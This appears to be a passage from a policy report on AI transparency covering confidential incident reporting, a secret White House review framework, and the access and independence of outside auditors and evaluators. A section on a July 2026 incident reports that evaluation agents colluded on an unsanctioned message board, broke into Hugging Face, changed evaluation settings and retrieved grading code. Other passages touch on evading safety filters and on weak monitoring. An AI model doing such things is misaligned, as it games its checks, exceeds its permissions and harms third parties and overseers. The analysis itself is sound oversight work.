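Charnock and colleagues draw on a 2025 report by Acharya and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They say the report also proposes regular reporting on internal models, along with outside evaluations or an oversight body. It warns that policymakers cannot assess the risks of models they know little about, and that someone could steal or sabotage such a model.

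### Whether telling the government is enough

If officials receive the details, a developer could argue that nobody else needs them:

1. The government can keep the secret.
2. It can understand what it receives.
3. It will act on what it learns.
4. So a confidential report protects the public as well as publication would, without helping rivals or criminals.

#### Can the government keep the secret?

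The government is fairly good at withholding companies' information from people who request it. In October 2026, federal officials withheld 28 messages to AI companies partly because the messages drew on confidential customer lists. Hackers are a bigger worry. In 2020, Russian intelligence used a tampered update to SolarWinds software to break into several federal agencies, including the Commerce Department, which would receive the reports under the FRONTIER Act.

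The harm from a leak depends on what the reports contain. A two-page summary of a risk assessment probably contains little that a competitor could use, but officials may need the full test methods to judge whether a reassuring summary is right.

#### Can officials understand the reports?

The federal government's main center for testing AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November 8 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

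CAISI has no permanent leader. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now acting director.

This is only indirect evidence about who would read the reports, because CAISSI does not run the state reporting systems and the FRONTIER Act would put a new Under Secretary in charge of the federal one. In California and Illinois, the reports go to emergency agencies, which have plenty of experience with disasters but may have few people who understand how a frontier model works.

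Government experts can do good technical work when they have access. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic gave American and British government testers non-public versions of their safety filters, and that the testers found ways around them. They also report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. An official who had read only a summary of those systems would probably have missed these weaknesses.

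#### Will the government act?

The weakest assumption is that the government will act. SB 53 lets California's emergency office review an incident report and pass it on, but does not let the office stop a company from using a dangerous model. Federal policy relies mostly on companies to regulate themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the September 2026 agreement between President Trump and six companies as a continuation of this approach. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

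Some people also doubt CAISSI's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften findings that the industry dislikes, while others think the change could bring the center more influence and money. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios, the director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

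CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without these reports, outsiders have a harder time telling whether the center found a danger and whether anyone responded, though the halt in publication does not prove that anyone suppressed a finding.

An official who ignores a confidential warning may face no criticism, because nobody else knows about it. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by sending reports to more than one office, since a second recipient could at least ask the first what it had done. Illinois sends incident reports to both its emergency agency and its attorney general, and the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive the federal reports. Lawmakers could also require officials to publish how many reports they received and how many led to an investigation, which would reveal very little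 about any one company.

The value of a confidential warning therefore depends on the office that receives it, and the federal evidence from 2026 is not encouraging.

### The White House's secret framework

Confidential reporting keeps information about companies secret. In 2026 the White House also kept secret its own rules for reviewing their models.

President Trump signed an order in June asking AI companies to let the government preview powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished a voluntary framework for these reviews by its August 1 deadline. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

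The White House previewed the framework for selected technology companies in August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest labs while everyone else has to guess at the rules.

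The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7, and it sued on September 1. Allen (2026) sets out its case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the framework has no basis in legislation and lets the executive branch choose which companies can release their products and which customers can use them.

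The government first responded with 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had redacted almost everything. The pages showed little except that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework and a few related records. On October 30 the government refused to release any of them, even though the two sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes the government's list of what it withheld:

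- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May;
- 28 messages to AI companies, totaling 46 pages, that named the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release.

No outlet had reported the framework's publication by early December.

The government gave different reasons for withholding these records. For the 28 messages, it cited an exemption for confidential commercial information, among others. This is an ordinary reason for secrecy, since a company may not want rivals to know who its customers are. For the framework, it cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and an exemption for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. It did not cite the commercial exemption.

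Protecting trade secrets therefore doesn't justify hiding the framework. A tax authority can keep people's returns confidential and still publish the tax code. Similarly, the White House could keep what a company reveals about its model confidential while publishing which models it reviews, how long a review takes and what happens if it finds a danger. Some details might still need to stay secret, such as the exact problems in a hacking test. But the government maintained that it could not separate out and release any part of the seven pages.

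The claim about internal deliberations looks weak because the framework is finished. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that agencies cannot use the exemption for internal deliberations to withhold the "working law" they apply. The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not law, or it could win on national security alone. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

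Keeping the rules secret also makes confidential reporting harder to trust. If a company warns the White House about a dangerous model, outsiders cannot tell whether officials followed their own procedure. Kratsios and Cairncross, who would oversee the CAISSI staff moving to the White House, also run two of the offices that Protect Democracy is suing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 shows how the reporting duties work. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. According to an OpenAI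 statement quoted by Mowshowitz, on July 19 five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

The agents escaped during a test, so the break-in did not itself require a transparency report. California's SB 53 was the only state frontier law in force, and it probably did not require an incident report either. None of these accounts mentions an injury or damage close to $1 billion. The only kind of critical safety incident that might fit is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

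The message board and the changed settings could support that reading. OpenAI could answer that the agents bypassed restrictions without deceiving anyone, or that their behavior did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests would be harder to rely on, because this evaluation seems to have been designed to measure hacking ability rather than to provoke deception of OpenAI. If the duty applied and OpenAI discovered the July 19 events the same day, its report was due by August 3.

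No public account shows whether OpenAI filed a report. A records request would not reveal this, because California exempts these reports from disclosure. OpenAI might also have described the break-in in a quarterly summary of internal-use risk, which would be just as confidential. The state's first yearly report might include the incident, but only in anonymized form.

In this case the news came out anyway. Representative Houchin's remark in July about an AI system escaping its testing environment apparently referred to the break-in, and METR published its findings in August. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Because the break-in had been public for months by then, the incident cannot show whether a confidential report alone would have been enough to make the state act.

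The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because it makes a loss of control reportable even if nobody gets hurt. The bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have disputed this, but supposedly isolated agents attacking another company would seem to fit the term. Neither the state nor the federal reporting rules would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face, which most urgently needed to know, though lawmakers could easily add such a duty.

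#### The EU's exemption for research

Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including OpenAI, should send the AI Office a first report within five days when a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach. No public account shows whether OpenAI sent one. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

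Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover tests of unreleased models, The Next Web reports. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market. If this exclusion is read broadly, a developer would have no duty to the AI Office over an accident during such a test.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a way to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. If OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated, their escape does not fit that definition well, even though Hugging Face's systems are real.

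A better argument against the broad reading is that the Act already imposes some duties before release, such as notifying the Commission that a model will cross the compute threshold. OpenAI would also find it much harder to invoke the exclusion if the agents ran on a model it was already selling in the EU.

If the lawyers are right, a developer might have to report an accident with a released model but not a similar accident with a more capable model it was still testing.

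## Access for auditors and evaluators, and who controls what they publish

A developer can also show its secrets in full to someone who works for neither the company nor the government, and who tells the public only the conclusion. In the virus example, an experienced biologist could spend a week with the testers' laboratory records and then report whether the testing was thorough. The report would help the public judge how far to believe the company while revealing almost nothing about its methods to rivals.

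Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company shows evaluators the information behind its safety decisions, rather than publishing it all, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are then to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". The hard part turned out to be deciding how much of the evidence they may publish.

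### Three kinds of review

"Audit" can refer to several different jobs, and a lapse at Anthropic helps to distinguish them. The company runs filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that these filters had been off for 133 million contractor chats over the eleven months ending in April 2026.

A compliance audit checks whether a developer kept the commitments in its framework. The auditor would look up what Anthropic had promised about filters, see whether the promise covered contractors, and search the logs for the dates when the filters ran. Most of these questions have factual answers, so an auditor can usually report the answers without revealing how the filters work. But a developer can pass easily by promising little.

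In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the framework is good enough. If a framework openly exempted contractors from the filters, the developer could pass a compliance audit even if an assessor called the exemption dangerous. Reaching that conclusion requires much more judgment than checking compliance, and explaining it to the public may require revealing more of the developer's secrets.

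An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its internal systems and staff, and can do either job. Someone reading Anthropic's internal records in June 2025 might have noticed the missing filters about ten months before the gap ended. But an embedded evaluator also sees far more of a company's secrets than a visiting auditor does.

### What reviewers could see under the laws

Illinois will require a yearly compliance audit from 2028, and the auditor can read the passages that the developer redacts. The July U.S. House text of the federal FRONTIER Act would require a similar audit of every large frontier developer. The auditor would get timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but the developer could require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, keep them confidential, and follow limits on note-taking and copying.

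These limits hinder audits of some kinds of evidence more than others, although the bill does not distinguish between them. An auditor can read a two-page method and remember whether it was sound, but nobody can check eleven months of filter logs from memory.

Developers would face stricter rules for IVOs, the licensed organizations that would assess only the very large developers, than for compliance auditors. Any restrictions a developer placed on an IVO would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO's report would have to describe every material limit on what it could see. The compliance auditor must describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed but has no explicit duty to report such limits, so a reader might have to guess that the developer had withheld something.

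An IVO would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, given the probability and size of each. This is difficult to calculate because two competent assessors could easily disagree a hundredfold about the probability of an event that has never happened. On a simple reading, a 1-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths counts as ten expected deaths, which the benefits of a widely used model could easily outweigh, but a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as 1,000 expected deaths.

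The bill gives the IVO ways to report problems without publishing them. The IVO would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the IVO another seven to say whether the plan is enough. If new information overturned an earlier finding that a developer's precautions were acceptable, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's use.

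| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act IVO | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer comply with the act and its framework? | Did the developer comply with its framework? | Are its precautions adequate? | How large are particular risks? |
| Basis | State law, from 2028 | Pending bill | Pending bill | Voluntary agreement |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed bodies | Anthropic |
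| Who publishes the result | The developer | The developer | The developer | METR |
| Who can remove secrets first | The developer | The developer | The developer, though officials can dispute it | Anthropic |

The signatories of the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which those auditors might check, are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled.

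### How much access an audit needs

Companies and auditors have argued mostly about how much of a model an auditor may see. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much that access helps an auditor and whether something else could replace it.

They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job and varied three resources. Access ran from the model's answers alone, through the scores behind the answers, to the activity in its hidden layers. Data meant the number of queries the auditor could make. Compute meant the size of the probe. For each combination, they recorded the best score that any of their probe designs achieved:

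P(access, data, compute) = the best audit performance found with those resources

If two combinations give the same P, an auditor can use either one. A company that refused to show its model's hidden layers could then offer more queries instead without making the audit worse.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
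| Detect a developer that swaps in the answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to the early hidden layers |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first step into the hidden layers, with modest gains from more data and compute |

It makes sense that queries matter most for the first task. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, a gap of 15 percentage points. With 50 queries for each group, the standard error of an auditor's estimate of the gap is about 10 points, so the measured gap might be mostly chance. With 5,000 queries for each group, the standard error is about 1 point. The auditor can make this estimate without seeing inside the model.

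A dishonest developer could swap the model's answers, because it controls everything an auditor sees from outside. An auditor who can see the early hidden layers could probably tell which question the model received, because those layers are close to the input. A determined developer might fake that data too, unless the auditor, not the developer, ran the model.

The results for lies are more mixed. When the probe was tested on kinds of lies it had not been trained on, more access did not always help, but more compute did. Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should set access, data and compute together, based on the audit's purpose.

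This suggests that auditors can sometimes do good work without the most sensitive access, which is useful to anyone trying to protect trade secrets. But most of the models were tiny, none of the tasks involved catastrophic risk, and a better probe might have changed the exchange rates. The experiments also left out documents, logs and interviews, although the same approach could include them. In an audit of a frontier developer, these sources may matter more than access to hidden layers. An auditor investigating the missing filters would want to read the logs and interview the people who configured the system.

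The outside investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face shows how little access a reviewer may get. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They still uncovered the agents' message board and the scale of the attack, so even limited access was useful, but readers cannot know what other questions would have revealed.

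### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

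The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work. A second was to stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The fear is reasonable. Limits on notes and copies do little to protect an idea that fits in a sentence, such as the quick safety test in an earlier section, because an evaluator will remember it. But both proposals have drawbacks. An employee who wants to mention a safety problem to an evaluator is less likely to do so in front of a colleague. An evaluator who has seen several companies' methods is also one of the few people who can tell whether a supposed secret is already common knowledge. METR compared the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, which would have been harder if each reviewer had known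 only one company. A rule against evaluators moving straight to a job at a rival developer would address the same fear with smaller drawbacks.

Protecting secrets also affects what evaluators can report about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

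*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve reports as a whole. It said it usually cuts confidential details, and that evaluators may tell readers if the cuts were large.

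According to Stan, Reuters saw a contract stating that the labs already using it let reviewers publish confidential details without the company's consent. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of its own practice, so the terms probably vary a good deal between contracts.

Anthropic's reason for approving new firms' reports is also only partly convincing. An inexperienced evaluator may well misread a test, and the company should be able to point out mistakes, but it could do that by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply. It needs a right of approval only to stop a report that the evaluator still believes is correct.

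Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

### METR's review of the August risk report

The first review METR published after this announcement, on October 20, still followed the old terms. It covered Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Misaligned models pursue aims their developer did not intend.

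*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none to the conclusions.

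Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions therefore made Anthropic's safeguards look better to public readers than they were. Anthropic may not have intended this, since it had a security reason for hiding weaknesses in its monitoring.

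A member of the public who read both documents could work out that the missing passages were important and unfavorable. They could also see that the low rating depended heavily on the models' limits, so it might not hold after the next big gain in ability. The redacted report alone did not give readers enough information to reach either conclusion.

The same reader could not tell how weak the monitoring was. As an invented example, suppose the public evidence suggested that monitoring would catch 90% of serious misbehavior. METR's comment implies a lower figure, but it could be 85% or 40%, which would call for very different responses. The reader also could not judge whether METR had interpreted the examples correctly.

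METR got much more access for two documents published on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the internal report and extensive other private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

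So evaluators with more access could show less. Anthropic had not literally broken Amodei's promise, which covered key findings but not the evidence for them. Its stated reason for the redactions is partly commercial and partly about safety, since a method that helps a rival compete may also speed up a dangerous race. That reason is also very broad, because almost anything worth knowing about how AI speeds up research could help another developer do the same.

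### Whether reviewers know enough

Even good evaluators are working with young methods. This weakens an argument developers could make, that the public needs only the verdict once a trusted reviewer has read everything, because the reviewer would at least have to be competent. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a story for NPR, Huo (2026) reports many questions about the state of the science. Anthropic itself wants evaluators to understand how tests go wrong, for instance when a model behaves well only because it is being observed.

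METR had run into that problem in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic had missed in its assessment. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

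That last point is a reason not to rely on private access alone, because METR's confidence came partly from public evidence. A model that only the company's staff use has no such public record, and the August risk report disclosed one that Anthropic has no plans to release. A reviewer of such a model would have to rely much more on the tests.

Even complete access may not settle the question. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted in November had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it. Readers lose little by taking a competent auditor's word when the evidence is clear, as it would be for the missing filters. But if the evidence is ambiguous, the conclusion depends partly on the auditor's judgment, which readers can't test without seeing the evidence themselves. A trusted reviewer is therefore a better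 substitute for publication in a compliance audit than in an adequacy assessment.

There may also be too few people who can do the work. If each of the six companies in the White House Accord had a separate team of six, with no shared members, the teams would need 36 specialists who didn't work for any of the companies. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have expected a shortage. Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the first IVO with room for a client was licensed, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs.

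### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to independence. Anthropic also pays some of its evaluators. In September, it announced that it would fund a team from the consulting firm Accenture. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Under Anthropic's October criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one contract, but it might hope for more work from Anthropic.

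Personal ties may matter as much as money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants. Gyges also calls METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

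Gyges's point about authority is the strongest of these. METR discloses its ties, which lets readers discount its conclusions, and its reviews have not been flattering. But that candor would not help if Anthropic ended the arrangement just before an unfavorable report. Gyges goes too far, though, in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The two November documents gave the public information about Anthropic that no official had provided.

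The FRONTIER Act would fix some of this. It would bar a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the result. But the developer would still choose the next year's auditor, which could give a firm that wanted to be rehired a reason to be lenient. To get a license, IVOs would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, disclose their funding sources, and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. An IVO could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't carry out. This would give IVOs a reason to be strict that voluntary evaluators lack.

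The bill also protects IVOs from most lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue only over deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. That protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, but it makes losing the license the main penalty for careless work.

The developer would still pick its IVO from the licensed ones. If some were known to be lenient, developers would probably choose those. Congress could instead have the Under Secretary assign each developer an IVO and pay for it from a fee on all developers. This would be close to the pooled funding Anthropic says it prefers.

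### Bad news and missing evidence

METR has shown that an evaluator can publish unwelcome conclusions about a company that gave it access. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, says that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. The October comments on monitoring and the November finding about the warning threshold were no less critical.

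This record is good evidence about METR, but when a company can veto a review, the public sees only the reviews it allowed. Anthropic's restraint in October shows that it would accept some criticism, but not what it would have done with a finding that the risk was high, because METR has agreed with the company's low ratings each time, even when it faulted the argument for them. An evaluator who knows about the veto might also soften a draft without being asked.

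An IVO would be in a stronger position, because the developer could keep unfavorable findings from the public but not from the Under Secretary. The IVO's lead assessor would also have to certify that the report left out nothing material.

An evaluator who can't publish something should at least be able to say so. In November, METR was able to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on what Anthropic removed. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. OpenAI's rule that reviewers can mention large cuts is weaker, because a small cut can matter more than a large one. If OpenAI removed a single sentence saying that a safeguard had failed, the reviewer might not be free to mention the removal.

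Even with the terms it had, METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. In those cases, readers know that something important is missing but have only a vague idea of what it is.

A second opinion would help where the public cannot see the evidence. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate the findings of an earlier one, but does not require a different IVO to do it. If officials chose a different IVO, two groups with no reason to agree would have read the same ambiguous material. If they agreed, the public would have more reason to accept the verdict. If they disagreed, that would be worth publishing even if none of the evidence could be released.
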